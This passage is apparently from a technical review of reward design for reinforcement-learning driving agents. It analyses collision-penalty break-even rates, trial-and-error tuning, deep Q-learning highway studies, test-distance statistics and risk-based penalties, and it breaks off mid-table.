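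$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrival}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Rearranging gives the number of successful trips per crash at that point:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{arrival}) - G(\text{parked})}$$

To convert this into a distance, Knox and colleagues add the half trip that ends in the crash and multiply by the length of the route:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length}$$

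The intersection reward gives 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. Driving and waiting therefore score equally at 9.1 / 1.8, or about 5, successful crossings per crash, which makes $p$ about 83%. The route is about 20 metres long, so, counting the half-route driven before the crash, a car that collided every 5.56 × 0.02, or 0.11, kilometres would score as well as one that never set off.

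The break-even crash rate also depends on the time limit. The same paper has a version of the task with obstructed views and a 60-second limit. Waiting the full 60 seconds loses the car 3 points instead of 1, so if a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the car breaks even at one crash every 47 metres.

The crowd reward was the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 kilometres per collision. Its crash penalty is the steep one that grows with the square of the speed, but the car moves at little more than walking pace. (The audit's appendix prints a crash return of −515.71 here, which is evidently a slip. The formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to the published result.)

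For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would crash. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group, which has the most crashes per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. The result was roughly one collision every 2,000 kilometres. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. Under the crowd reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car. For the intersection reward to require driving as safe as the teenager's, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

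The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reward functions because the intersection task consists entirely of crossings, while ordinary driving includes long stretches without any. If a real trip had one such crossing per kilometre, the indifference point would be about 5.6 kilometres per collision, still about 360 times worse than the teenage driver. Police reports also miss minor collisions that a simulator counts, but neither correction comes close to closing the gap.

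### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from moving?

*DriveMind* (2025) offers only weak support for the usual objection to a heavier collision penalty, which is that a car that still crashes often will learn from it to stop driving altogether. In one of the paper's comparisons, the only reward was a penalty for collisions, and PPO learned to drive at a speed near zero. Standing still was the best policy there because the car had nothing to gain from moving. The objection concerns a car that could earn more by driving but settles on standing still before it learns how.

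Knox and colleagues answer that the right level of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives, while the reward function should describe the task, which doesn't change as the car improves. They therefore propose starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value, which they would set according to the risk people accept. In the overtaking example, the car that crashes on 5% of its attempts and gives up under a penalty of 1,000 averages +0.45 under a penalty of 10, so it keeps practising. Once it crashes on only 0.5% of attempts, the designer can raise the penalty to 100 and the average is still about +0.5. At 0.05%, the penalty can rise to 1,000. Starting from a reasonably good policy, or using shaping with a proper guarantee, could serve the same purpose.

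The reply is logically sound, but the audit did not test it. The audit lists as future work an experiment to show that cars can learn from a reward function that passes the checks. The schedule also helps only with the early phase and does not reduce the noise from very rare crashes.

### From the reward function to the driving

An audit scores a reward formula without running a policy. A car trained on the roundabout reward can also arrive, which scores higher than either crashing or staying parked. Slowing from 5 to 4 metres per second lowers the reward for the whole trip by about 6 points, while a crash halfway lowers it by more than 600, mostly because the car loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. Slowing down therefore raises the expected reward if it reduces the chance of a crash by about one percentage point. That is a poor safety standard for a trip of 125 metres, but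 the reward still gives the car a clear incentive to avoid crashing.

The audit's undiscounted returns also differ from the discounted returns used in training, in one case by a lot. Knox and colleagues report that training with the turn-command reward used a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so a crash three seconds ahead kept only 4% of its weight.

Crashes in a published experiment may happen because the learner failed to maximise the reward function, rather than because of the function itself. Readers could tell which if papers reported the return alongside the crash rate, but only three of the eight closely read papers with reward shaping did so.

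### Tuning by trial and error

Eight author groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight described the same process. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at how it drove, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied with the driving.

The habits rewarded in the 13 publications that used reward shaping include keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight, not changing lanes and leaving the turn signal off. A fixed penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. The one clear loophole was in the racing game, whose designers reported that their cars missed the best racing line partly because the reward held them to the middle of the track. The audit found no catastrophic loopholes, probably because a designer who watches the car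 would notice one and patch the formula. All ten reward functions that the audit read closely lacked at least one attribute it considers necessary. These attributes include obeying the law, fuel, wear and the effects on people outside the car.

Reward weights tuned by trial and error may work only for the algorithm, training time and roads used during tuning, and any rival algorithm tested on the same reward starts at a disadvantage. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their latest reward function. In a small grid world where a creature must drink before it can eat, they also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the creature fed itself after training. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated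 with the old one.

Thirty experts were then asked to train the best creature they could in a grid world. Of these, 68% overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy did not perform the task. The experts tended to rate how good each step was, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards from all the steps. The roundabout designers may have made the same mistake in setting a penalty of 10 against a reward of 5 per step. Driving differs greatly from a grid world, but it is also much more complex, so the error rate is unlikely to be lower.

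Language models can now tune reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward code, trains a simulated robot on it, studies the result and revises the code. In the humanoid robot tests, nine of 67 trained policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own score, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two hand-written scripts scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards and rocking in place. Only two people rated the movement and none of the tasks involved driving, but automating reward design evidently doesn't remove the need to check what behaviour the score rewards.

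Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every term in money. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. A designer could then use public figures to weight a crash against a minute's delay, though Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy this way.

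### Reviews since the audit

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues covers several of the same papers, so it is only partly independent evidence. It criticizes how designers combine reward terms and does not calculate risk tolerance. Most of the papers add the terms up, which gives safety no priority over progress. Others weight the terms, often by hand and with no guidance on the right balance, and weights that suit one manoeuvre may be wrong for another. Nine papers leave out comfort. None adapts the reward to its context, such as the weather or the type of road, and none counts fuel or other costs. The review also finds no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward function could use.

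The review discusses ranking the objectives instead of weighting them. One of the papers trains a DQN that considers lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort in strict order, so that no gain in comfort can make up for a safety violation. The designer still has to choose a threshold for each objective by hand. The review favors rulebooks, which rank rules by priority, can treat some as equally important and need no thresholds.

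Abouelazm and colleagues also criticise the eight checks because a person has to apply them and some are impractical for something as complicated as driving. Nobody can list by hand every bad habit that a formula might reward. They call for automatic validation, perhaps starting from software that generates dangerous scenes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) automates part of the work. Its Trajectory Alignment Coefficient turns the check on preference order into a score by measuring how closely a person's ranking of behaviours matches the ranking by return. In a study with 11 practitioners, access to the score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked reward functions that trained good policies. The score still depends on someone including the crash and the parked car among the behaviours to rank.

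More recent work suggests that the habits persist. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the reward terms in studies that use CARLA by purpose, but does not show what the terms add up to. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for a collision and lets the car drive on afterwards, so a car that collides once and then reaches the goal scores 0.25, which is more than it would get by staying parked.

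Some reward functions encourage a car to stop when it should drive. *CaRL* (2025) examines the reward behind Roach, an earlier learned driver for CARLA, which scored only 22 out of 100 on a benchmark of long routes. That function rewards the car for holding the right speed, which is zero at a red light. A car that stays stopped when the light turns green can earn this reward again at the next red, with no risk of collision in the meantime. The drive also ends if the car strays 3.5 metres from a precomputed lane. If that lane changes at a fixed point and another vehicle is in the way, the car has to stop and wait, even on a highway, where another vehicle may hit it from behind. Comparing the rewards for crashing and staying parked would not reveal either fault, because that test only detects reward functions that penalise crashing too little.

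## Deep Q-learning on simulated highways

Simulation experiments measure how a car drives, which an audit of the reward formula cannot do. In most of them, one car learns to drive on a three-lane highway through some form of deep Q-learning and is compared with a hand-coded driver. The hand-coded driver usually controls its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model and its lane changes with MOBIL (Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane changes). Under MOBIL, a car changes lanes when the move lets it accelerate enough to be worthwhile and does not force the car behind it in the new lane to brake hard.

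### The first DQN truck

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018), in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Double DQN to drive a 16.5-metre truck and trailer among eight cars. They knew of no earlier work that had applied DQN to speed and lane-change decisions. The truck chose an action once a second. In one version it chose only the lane, and the Intelligent Driver Model set the speed. In the other it also chose among four accelerations, from full braking at 9 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s². The cars around it kept to their lanes but changed speed often and sharply, so that the truck would learn to keep its distance.

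The agent earned up to 1 point each second for the distance it covered. It lost 1 point for each lane change. A collision or leaving the road lost it 10 points and ended the drive. It also lost 10 points for coming within 4.8 metres, one car length, of another vehicle, but the drive continued.

Crashing at full speed lowered the truck's return by about 110, of which the collision penalty was only 10. The rest was the reward the truck would have earned by driving on. Hoel and colleagues kept the last step of each successful drive out of the replay memory, so the network never learned that drives end after 800 metres. At their discount factor of 0.99, endless driving at full speed is worth 100.

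Each version was trained five times, and every run was tested on 1,000 random drives. With a convolutional network, which processes each surrounding car with the same weights, neither version had any collisions at the end of training. The truck that chose only its lane was about as fast as the hand-written driver, and the one that also chose its speed was about 10% faster. With a fully connected network and the same reward, the truck that chose both lane and speed crashed in 14% of its drives, and 20 million training steps did not solve the problem. The reward formula alone is therefore a poor predictor of how safely a trained car will drive.

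The lane-choosing truck first learned never to change lanes, which kept it from crashing but left it stuck behind slow cars. It needed about 600,000 steps to learn to overtake. The speed-choosing truck at first accelerated most of the time and ran into the cars ahead. When Hoel and colleagues removed the lane-change penalty, the truck kept alternating between left and right lane changes and drove along between two lanes.

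### Makantasis and colleagues' highway car

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) gives its full reward formula and compares the trained car with a provably optimal one. A longer version, *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019), adds training details and further tests.

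The car senses three lanes, divided into tiles one metre long, up to 100 metres ahead. Each tile holds the speed of the vehicle on it, or 0 if it is empty, or −1 if it lies off the road. Once a second the car picks one of seven actions: change lane to the left or right, accelerate or brake at 1 or 2 m/s², or carry on as before. With the published weights filled in, the reward is

$$r_t = -\sum_i f(\delta_i) - 0.5\,(v_t - v_d)^2 - 20\,n_t - 0.01\,(v_t - v_{t-1})^2 - 0.01\,c_t$$

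Here $v_t$ is the car's speed and $v_d$ its desired speed, 21 m/s. The indicator $c_t$ is 1 if the car has just changed lane. For a vehicle in the same lane at distance $\delta_i$, the penalty for closeness is

$$f(\delta_i) = e^{-(\delta_i-\delta_0)}$$

and for vehicles in other lanes it is 0. The distance $\delta_0$ is the minimum safe one. At that distance $f$ reaches 1, and the study counts anything closer as a collision, so $n_t$ is the number of vehicles the car is "colliding" with.

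Makantasis and colleagues set the weights by trial and error. They explain that a small weight on speed would make the car crawl or even stand still. The weight they chose penalises slowness very heavily. A car held up at 16 m/s loses 12.5 points a second, so it loses more in two seconds behind a slow vehicle than in one second at the edge of the collision zone, where the penalty is 21. A stationary car loses 220.5 points a second. The formula does penalise deeper intrusions heavily, since the exponential term alone is 148 at five metres inside the limit. The comfort terms hardly count. The penalty for a lane change is 0.01, while driving 1 m/s too slowly loses 0.5 points every second.

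The first experiment uses a simple simulator in which the other vehicles hold a constant speed between 12 and 17 m/s and never change lanes. One vehicle enters the road every two seconds, the tenth is the learning car, and each drive lasts 60 seconds. The network is a Double DQN with a discount factor of 0.995 and a replay memory of only 2,000 experiences, or about 33 drives. If the car crashes in 2% of its drives, the memory contains no crashes about half the time. A filter blocks lane changes that would cause an immediate collision.

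Because this traffic is perfectly predictable, Makantasis and colleagues could use dynamic programming to compute the best possible driving for the same reward and actions. That method is too slow for use on the road. Each row of the table covers 100 drives and gives the trained car's figure first, then the optimal one.

| One vehicle enters every | Collisions | Lane changes | Time at desired speed |
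|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 0 / 0 | 81 / 84 | 73% / 85% |
| 4 seconds | 0 / 0 | 115 / 127 | 64% / 83% |
| 2 seconds (as in training) | 0 / 0 | 108 / 120 | 62% / 87% |
| 1 second | 2 / 0 | 62 / 70 | 56% / 72% |

The optimal driver never collided, so the formula was good enough for crash-free driving in a predictable world, as expected from the theory of collision penalties. The trained car collided twice and was slower in every row because it had learned imperfectly. Both collisions happened in traffic twice as dense as in training. When the researchers added errors of 5 to 15% to the measured positions, there were three or four collisions in 100 drives in the densest traffic.

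The second experiment used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with 600 vehicles per lane per hour. Some drivers had a desired speed of 25 m/s and others 18 or 16 m/s, and a setting made them drive either perfectly or imperfectly. The next table compares the trained car (first figure) with a car driven by SUMO's default rules (second figure), again over 100 one-minute drives.

| Slow drivers' speed | Other drivers | Collisions | Lane changes per drive | Mean speed, m/s |
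|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | perfect | 2 / 0 | 1.93 / 0.99 | 20.71 / 20.22 |
| 18 m/s | imperfect | 3 / 0 | 1.92 / 0.89 | 20.09 / 19.57 |
| 16 m/s | perfect | 2 / 0 | 2.02 / 0.33 | 20.04 / 18.41 |
| 16 m/s | imperfect | 4 / 0 | 1.83 / 0.31 | 19.87 / 17.67 |

The trained car was 2 to 12% faster and changed lanes two to six times as often, but it collided 11 times in 400 drives covering about 484 kilometres, or once every 44 kilometres. The collisions were its own fault, because the simulator's safety mechanisms stayed on for all the other vehicles. They were off for the trained car, so SUMO's collision-free record is less impressive than it looks. Makantasis and colleagues call the collision rate prohibitive for real roads. Fixed safety rules added to the network later reduced it to zero in the same tests.

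### Other reward formulas

Five more studies differ widely in design. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alizadeh, Moghadam and colleagues, 2019) trained a DQN on noisy measurements. *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) ran several learning methods through the same highway tests in CARLA. *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues, 2021) studied driving at junctions. *DRNet* (Xu, Chen and Wang, 2024) added a setting for driving style, and *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (Zhang, Li and Zhou, 2026) combined lane choice with continuous acceleration.

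| Study | State | Actions | Collision term | Speed term | Lane-change term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel and colleagues | Positions and speeds of 8 cars | Lane, or lane and 4 accelerations | −10, also for a gap under 4.8 m | Up to 1 a second | −1 | Collisions in 0 to 14% of drives, depending on the network |
| Makantasis and colleagues | Speeds on a grid of 1 m tiles | Lane and 4 accelerations | −20, plus exponential closeness penalty | −0.5 × squared gap to desired speed | −0.01 | Collisions in 2 to 4% of drives |
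| Alizadeh and colleagues | Noisy positions and speeds | Lane | −50, and −5 for time to collision under 1.8 s | Speed gained since the start | −1 | 0 collisions in 100 drives, MOBIL 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Overhead image | Lane | −1 | Up to 0.2 a step | −1, and no speed reward | DQN variant 2.4% collisions, MOBIL 4.0% |
| Kurzer and colleagues | When others will occupy each metre of the path | Accelerate, hold, brake | −115, also for near-collisions | −0.01 per m/s too slow, −0.03 too fast | None | 9.6 to 22.9% collisions or near-collisions |
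| Xu and colleagues | Grid over three time steps | Lane, accelerate, brake | Large penalty, plus a filter on unsafe actions | Up to −1 for missing desired speed | Up to −1 for missing desired distance | Safer and faster than Double DQN |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four nearest vehicles and the lane | Lane, with continuous acceleration | Grows with closeness, weight 20 | −0.5 × squared gap to a safe following speed | Up to 20 for moving to the faster lane | 0 collisions in 400 drives |

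The size of a collision penalty means little without the other reward terms. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a lane change and a crash each carry a penalty of 1 point. A car stuck at 30 km/h earns 0.1 per decision and would earn 0.2 at its target of 60 km/h, so it needs about 11 decisions at the higher speed to make up for a lane change. The test drives also ended after a fixed distance of about 390 metres. A per-step reward proportional to speed adds up to the same total over a fixed distance at any speed, so apart from discounting, overtaking gains nothing and loses 1 point per lane change. Hoel and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the end of the drive from the network.

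This may explain the odd result for A2C, an actor-critic method related to PPO. During training it reached about the same return as PPO and the DQN variant. In the tests, however, it hardly ever changed lanes and averaged 28.5 km/h, compared with 42.2 for PPO and 38.1 for the DQN variant. Despite its lower speed, it also crashed most often, in 5.6% of its drives against 2.8% for PPO.

Kurzer and colleagues give near-collisions the same penalty as collisions, 115. A near-collision means crossing another vehicle's path with less than 10 metres to spare or closing to within a metre of the vehicle ahead. A stationary car loses only about 0.13 per 0.4-second step, which with discounting can never add up to more than 13.3. Crossing at once is therefore better than waiting for ever only if the risk of a collision or near-collision is below about 11%, and a car that waits for a better gap can usually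 do better than one that waits for ever.

They tested three agents on 13 road layouts, with 1,000 drives on each. The agent trained on a junction with one lane in each direction had a collision or near-collision in 22.9% of its drives, but almost never failed to cross within the 100-second limit. An agent trained on three lanes in each direction, where crossing is harder, had a rate of 9.6%, but ran out of time in a further 6% of drives because it sometimes stopped before the junction and waited. Both had the same reward, so the difference came from the traffic in which they trained.

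Xu and colleagues let the designer choose a driving style by setting the distance from the vehicle ahead at which the car should change lanes, from long for a cautious driver to short for an aggressive one. The penalty is proportional to the difference between the actual and desired distances, so as written, it is the same for changing lanes too early as for changing equally too late. Their published comparisons vary the car's sensing range and the amount of traffic but not the style, so they don't show how many more collisions an aggressive setting would cause. Their main measure multiplies average speed by the share of crash-free drives and divides by the number of lane changes, which means a car that almost never changed lanes could score very well.

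### Cars that hang back

Each of the seven studies in the table reports its main results for a single set of reward weights. Evidence on the effect of changing a weight is therefore scattered, and much of it concerns cars that become too cautious.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added a speed reward because a collision penalty of −1 alone made the car too conservative, as in the collision-only test in *DriveMind*. *Facilitating Connected Autonomous Vehicle Operations Using Space-weighted Information Fusion* (2020) describes the same trade-off qualitatively. Heavier weights on speed and arrival make the car fast and aggressive, while heavier weights on collisions and lane changes make it cautious and late to arrive.

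*Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) does vary its weights one at a time. It trains a car to recover from a skid without hitting anything, using a different learning method from DQN. With the safety weight at 0.8, the car succeeded in 81.8% of its tests. Raising only that weight to 1.2 lowered the success rate, which the paper attributes to excessive caution. However, each setting had only 100 test drives, and chance alone can move a rate like this by seven or eight percentage points.

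*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) tried 50 random combinations of two penalties, one for changing lane and one for driving outside the right-hand lane. A safety check prevented collisions throughout, so the penalties could affect only speed and lane use. Some of the resulting cars just drove straight ahead, and one of these would have had the fewest violations, so the researchers excluded them before choosing the combination with the fewest violations.

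Passive driving can also have causes other than the reward weights. Ronecker and Zhu trained three agents with the same reward, which gave 1,000 for finishing the scenario and had no separate collision term. Two received a list of the other vehicles and learned to overtake. The third received the same scene as a grid, and during training it tended to stay behind the slower cars and never finish. But after the best of its three training runs, it completed all 100 test drives, so the reward did not prevent it from overtaking.

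If hanging back earns the highest return, the reward weights are wrong, but if an overtaking driver would earn more under the same formula, the car needs better inputs or longer training. Scoring MOBIL with the car's own reward function is an easy way to tell which is the case, and Alizadeh and colleagues published that comparison.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The figures from 2018 and 2019 are now mostly of historical interest. The simulated cars in those studies chose from short lists of actions. Most of the recent changes concern how the car acts and what traffic it meets, while the reward has changed little.

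Zhang and colleagues use a parametrized deep Q-network, which removes the need to divide acceleration into discrete levels. One network proposes a forward and a sideways acceleration for each option of moving left, staying in lane or moving right. A second network estimates the Q-value of each option with its accelerations, and the car takes the option with the highest value. Because the car chooses its lane and acceleration together, it can speed up to reach a gap. In the tests, it starts level with a car in the next lane that is moving at the same speed. MOBIL does not change lanes from there, but the trained car accelerates and moves in ahead of its neighbour.

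The collision penalty applies before contact, when another vehicle is less than 14 metres away along the road and less than 2.8 metres to the side, and it grows logarithmically as those distances shrink. At 7 metres along the road and 1.4 metres to the side, the car loses 40 points a step, twice what it can earn by moving towards the faster lane. The trained car accelerated and braked more gently in all four scenarios than a hand-written driver using MOBIL and the Intelligent Driver Model. Its shortest time to collision was between 9 and 19 seconds, compared with under 5 for the hand-written driver. The comparison covers comfort and safety but not speed, and the scenarios start from a position that MOBIL handles badly.

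Other recent papers still use older algorithms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) builds on the standard DQN, and *A Hybrid Input based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Change Decision-Making* (2025) uses PPO. The PPO paper subtracts 500 for a collision but only 10 for leaving the road. It adds a reward for distance covered and up to 1,000 for success. By contrast, *BXRL* (2026) describes HighJax, a four-lane port of highway-env with fifty other vehicles, which keeps the collision penalty at 1. The car can choose only between 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so an overly cautious policy in this test drives at 20 m/s and never stops.

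The 2025 work on adversarial behaviour instead changes the traffic by training a second car to make the ego vehicle fail without itself colliding. The ego vehicle therefore faces harder traffic than scripted drivers would provide.

### Scripted traffic and home-made scores

The scripted behavior of the surrounding vehicles determines how much risky driving a car can do without crashing. Kurzer and colleagues programmed the other vehicles to ignore the ego vehicle, because a car trained among drivers who always brake for it may learn to cut in dangerously. They point out that some of their collisions would not occur in real traffic, where people do brake. Makantasis and colleagues kept the other cars' safety mechanisms on, so some of their trained car's collision-free drives may be due to the vehicles behind it avoiding a crash. Real drivers fall somewhere between these two models, and neither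 study establishes where.

Alizadeh and colleagues measured how much the script matters. They trained one DQN among cars that never changed lane and another among cars that used MOBIL, then tested both in the livelier traffic. With noise-free measurements, the first earned 87% of the reward that MOBIL earned and the second 99%. With errors of 15%, the first fell to 58% while the second rose to 120%, since MOBIL itself coped badly with the noise. (The captions on the results swap the two agents, but the text makes clear which is which.)

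Collisions are a fairer basis than reward for comparing the DQN with MOBIL, because only the DQN was trained to maximise reward. With measurement errors of 5%, the better DQN had no collisions in 100 drives and MOBIL had eight, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. This is decent evidence that a network trained on noisy data handles noise better than a rule that does not filter its measurements. A rule that filtered the noise would be a stronger baseline.

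Designers also tend to tune their own method when comparing it with others. Makantasis and colleagues adjusted their weights until the car drove well, and Ronecker and Zhu reported the best policy found during training. Hoel and colleagues were more careful, averaging over five runs and testing on new random drives, but they took most of MOBIL's settings from the original paper without retuning them for their truck.

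### How many crash-free kilometres?

A clean record in a short test says very little about rare crashes. Suppose a car crashes on average once every $N$ kilometres. The chance that it drives $n$ kilometres without a crash is about $e^{-n/N}$. This falls to 5% when

$$n = N \ln 20 \approx 3N$$

By the rule of three, a tester needs about $3N$ kilometres without a crash to show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than once every $N$ kilometres. A single crash during testing raises the requirement to about $4.7N$ kilometres.

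The values of $N$ come from human drivers. In the audit by Knox and colleagues, a drunk teenager has one reported collision per 2,000 kilometres. Removing the factor of 37 for alcohol gives about one per 74,000 kilometres for a sober teenager. Liu and Feng give one death per 160 million kilometres. The last column converts each distance into one-minute drives at 20 m/s, like those Makantasis and colleagues used.

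| Human benchmark | One event per | Crash-free distance needed | One-minute drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk driver aged 16 or 17, reported collisions | 2,000 km | 6,000 km | 5,000 |
| Ordinary driver of that age, reported collisions | 74,000 km | 222,000 km | 185,000 |
| Human drivers in general, deaths | 160 million km | 480 million km | 400 million |

A hundred crash-free drives of this length cover 120 kilometres, which rules out only cars that crash more than once every 40 kilometres. The fully trained trucks of Hoel and colleagues had the best record, with 5,000 drives covering 4,000 kilometres across the five runs. That rules out an average worse than about one crash every 1,300 kilometres, which is still not enough to show that the trucks are as safe as the drunk teenager. The 400 clean drives of Zhang and colleagues are much weaker evidence than their number suggests. In three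 of the four scenarios, the vehicles start from fixed positions and the other cars hold a constant speed, so a trained policy would drive nearly the same way every time.

Showing that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers takes more driving than showing that it is no worse. Wang and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that proving a fatality rate 20% below the human rate would take more than 14.2 billion kilometres. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 89 deaths and the safer cars about 71, a difference only about twice the ordinary chance variation in such a count.

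Simulators could supply the distance. At one decision a second, driving 480 million kilometres at 20 m/s takes 24 billion decisions, which is feasible for software that runs billions of interactions in days. The rule of three, however, assumes that the test drives are a random sample of the driving the car will meet, and simulated traffic contains only what its developers put in. Wang and colleagues' results show this problem on a small scale. In random traffic, their DQN variant was the safest of the four drivers, colliding in 2.4% of drives. They then tested the same network in 422 fixed scenarios, some with situations absent from training, such as a stationary vehicle appearing ahead. It collided in 40 of them, including all 30 variants of one layout, while PPO collided in three and MOBIL in two.

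## Experiments that change how safety enters the objective

The highway studies each used one reward formula and reported how the car drove under it. Other experiments keep the roads, the traffic and usually the network the same, and change only how the training objective handles safety. Designers have tried penalizing the car for danger before any crash, ranking safety above progress, capping expected harm, and leaving safety to fixed rules outside the network.

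### Charging for danger before a crash

A year after criticising crash-only penalties in their review, Abouelazm and colleagues tried an alternative. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, they kept the collision penalty and added a second one that grows as the car nears another vehicle or an obstacle. For a car following another along the road, it works out as

$$\text{penalty} = \left[\left(\frac{g}{r}\right)^4 + 1\right]^{-4}$$

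where $g$ is the gap between the vehicles and $r$ is the gap the designer wants. The penalty is 1 at contact, 0.78 at half the desired gap and 0.06 at the full gap. The complete formula adds a similar term for the sideways gap.

This penalty has two versions, each with a weight of one half. One uses a fixed $r$ of 2 metres. The other uses the distance the car needs to stop safely if the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, which is 4.7 metres when both travel at 4 metres per second. Where paths cross, a penalty based on time to collision replaces the second version. It starts when the time to collision is 7 seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. Only the most dangerous vehicle counts at each step. The combined penalty can reach 1 per step, equal to the maximum reward for progress, so speeding through a very dangerous gap gives no net reward.

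The group calls the reward hierarchical, but it is a single weighted sum, and the hierarchy comes from the weights. Progress has a weight of 1, keeping to the lane and the target speed 0.25, and comfort about 0.06.

To test the idea, they trained DQNs to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA. The networks took a camera image and laser measurements as input and chose a target speed and a position in the lane. They were tested on three intersections not used in training. The table lists results for the reward without the risk penalty first, then with it. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

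| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Route completed | Mean speed, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% / 19.6% | 0.2% / 7.3% | 72% / 79% | 3.26 / 3.47 |
| 0.75 | 53.9% / 30.5% | 0.1% / 8.9% | 60% / 71% | 3.13 / 3.11 |
| 1.0 | 62.7% / 38.8% | 0.0% / 12.8% | 52% / 63% | 2.91 / 2.78 |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, and the cars hardly slowed down. The abstract gives this as a 21% decrease, but the relative decrease is about 40%. Many more cars left the road, probably because the risk penalty pushed them towards the edge, away from other vehicles. The combined rate of collisions and road departures therefore fell by only about 11 points on average. The published collision rates don't include any measure of variation between training runs.

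A car that received only progress, traffic-rule and end-of-drive rewards left the road in 17 to 23% of drives. Adding terms for lane, speed and comfort cut this to almost zero, but the collision rate in the densest traffic stayed at about 62%. The drop in collisions therefore came from the risk penalty, not from a more detailed reward.

The penalty for close approaches isn't potential-based, so it may change the best policy, and the designers want it to. Their collision penalty is lenient: with the published weights, arriving earns up to 50 and a crash at 3 metres per second loses 37.5. Ignoring the smaller step rewards, driving has the same expected reward as parking at a crash risk of 57%. Penalising close approaches moves the best policy towards caution, which a potential-based term could not do.

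The complaint still has some force, because penalising closeness can also produce unintended behaviour, and the cars that left the road look like an example. A direct test, which the group did not run, would train one car with the risk penalty and another with the same quantity in potential-based form. If both improved equally, the benefit would come from faster learning, and the designer could get it without changing the objective.

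The reward does pass a simpler check based on the group's motivating example, in which a car drives into an obstacle because waiting behind it loses more points. Under the new weights, a stopped car loses 0.125 per step for missing its target speed. With a discount factor of 0.99, that adds up to at most 12.5, while even the gentlest collision loses 25.

### What the network attends to

A reward can also change how a network uses its inputs. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared three networks with the same design but different rewards, all trained on the same recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The basic reward subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road or for running a red light. The minimal reward also gives 0.2 for progress and subtracts 0.2 for leaving the route. The complete reward adds small terms for comfort and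 speeding, and a penalty that grows to 0.2 as time to collision falls from 1.5 seconds to zero.

The networks give each of 280 pieces of information about the scene a weight, called attention, that sets how much it contributes to later processing. With the complete reward, 5.6% of the attention went to other road users and 16% to the planned route, compared with 4.2% and 34% with the minimal reward. In 16 of the 26 scenes with enough calm driving to compare, the complete-reward network gave more attention to other road users even when there was no risk of collision. In the other ten, the difference was absent or reversed.

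More attention to other cars did not clearly make the driving safer. The basic, minimal and complete rewards had accuracy scores of 96.7%, 97.3% and 97.4%, and differences that small are within the variation between training runs. On the 50 scenes used for the attention analysis, the complete-reward network ended eight drives early in a collision or off the road, while the minimal-reward network ended none that way. That difference would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but the comparison covers only one trained network of each kind. The basic network appeared in only three scenes and crashed in two.

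The study also added the time-to-collision penalty at the same time as the comfort and speeding terms, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Attention weights are at best a rough guide to what determines a network's decisions, as Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge. The study is decent evidence that reward terms alter what a network processes, but it doesn't provide any evidence that a closeness penalty reduces crashes in a policy that already drives well.

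### Ranking safety above progress

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in progress can pay for any increase in risk. Ranking the objectives is meant to prevent this. Suppose a car approaching a junction has three actions, with these expected returns for safety and for progress:

| Action | Safety | Progress | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
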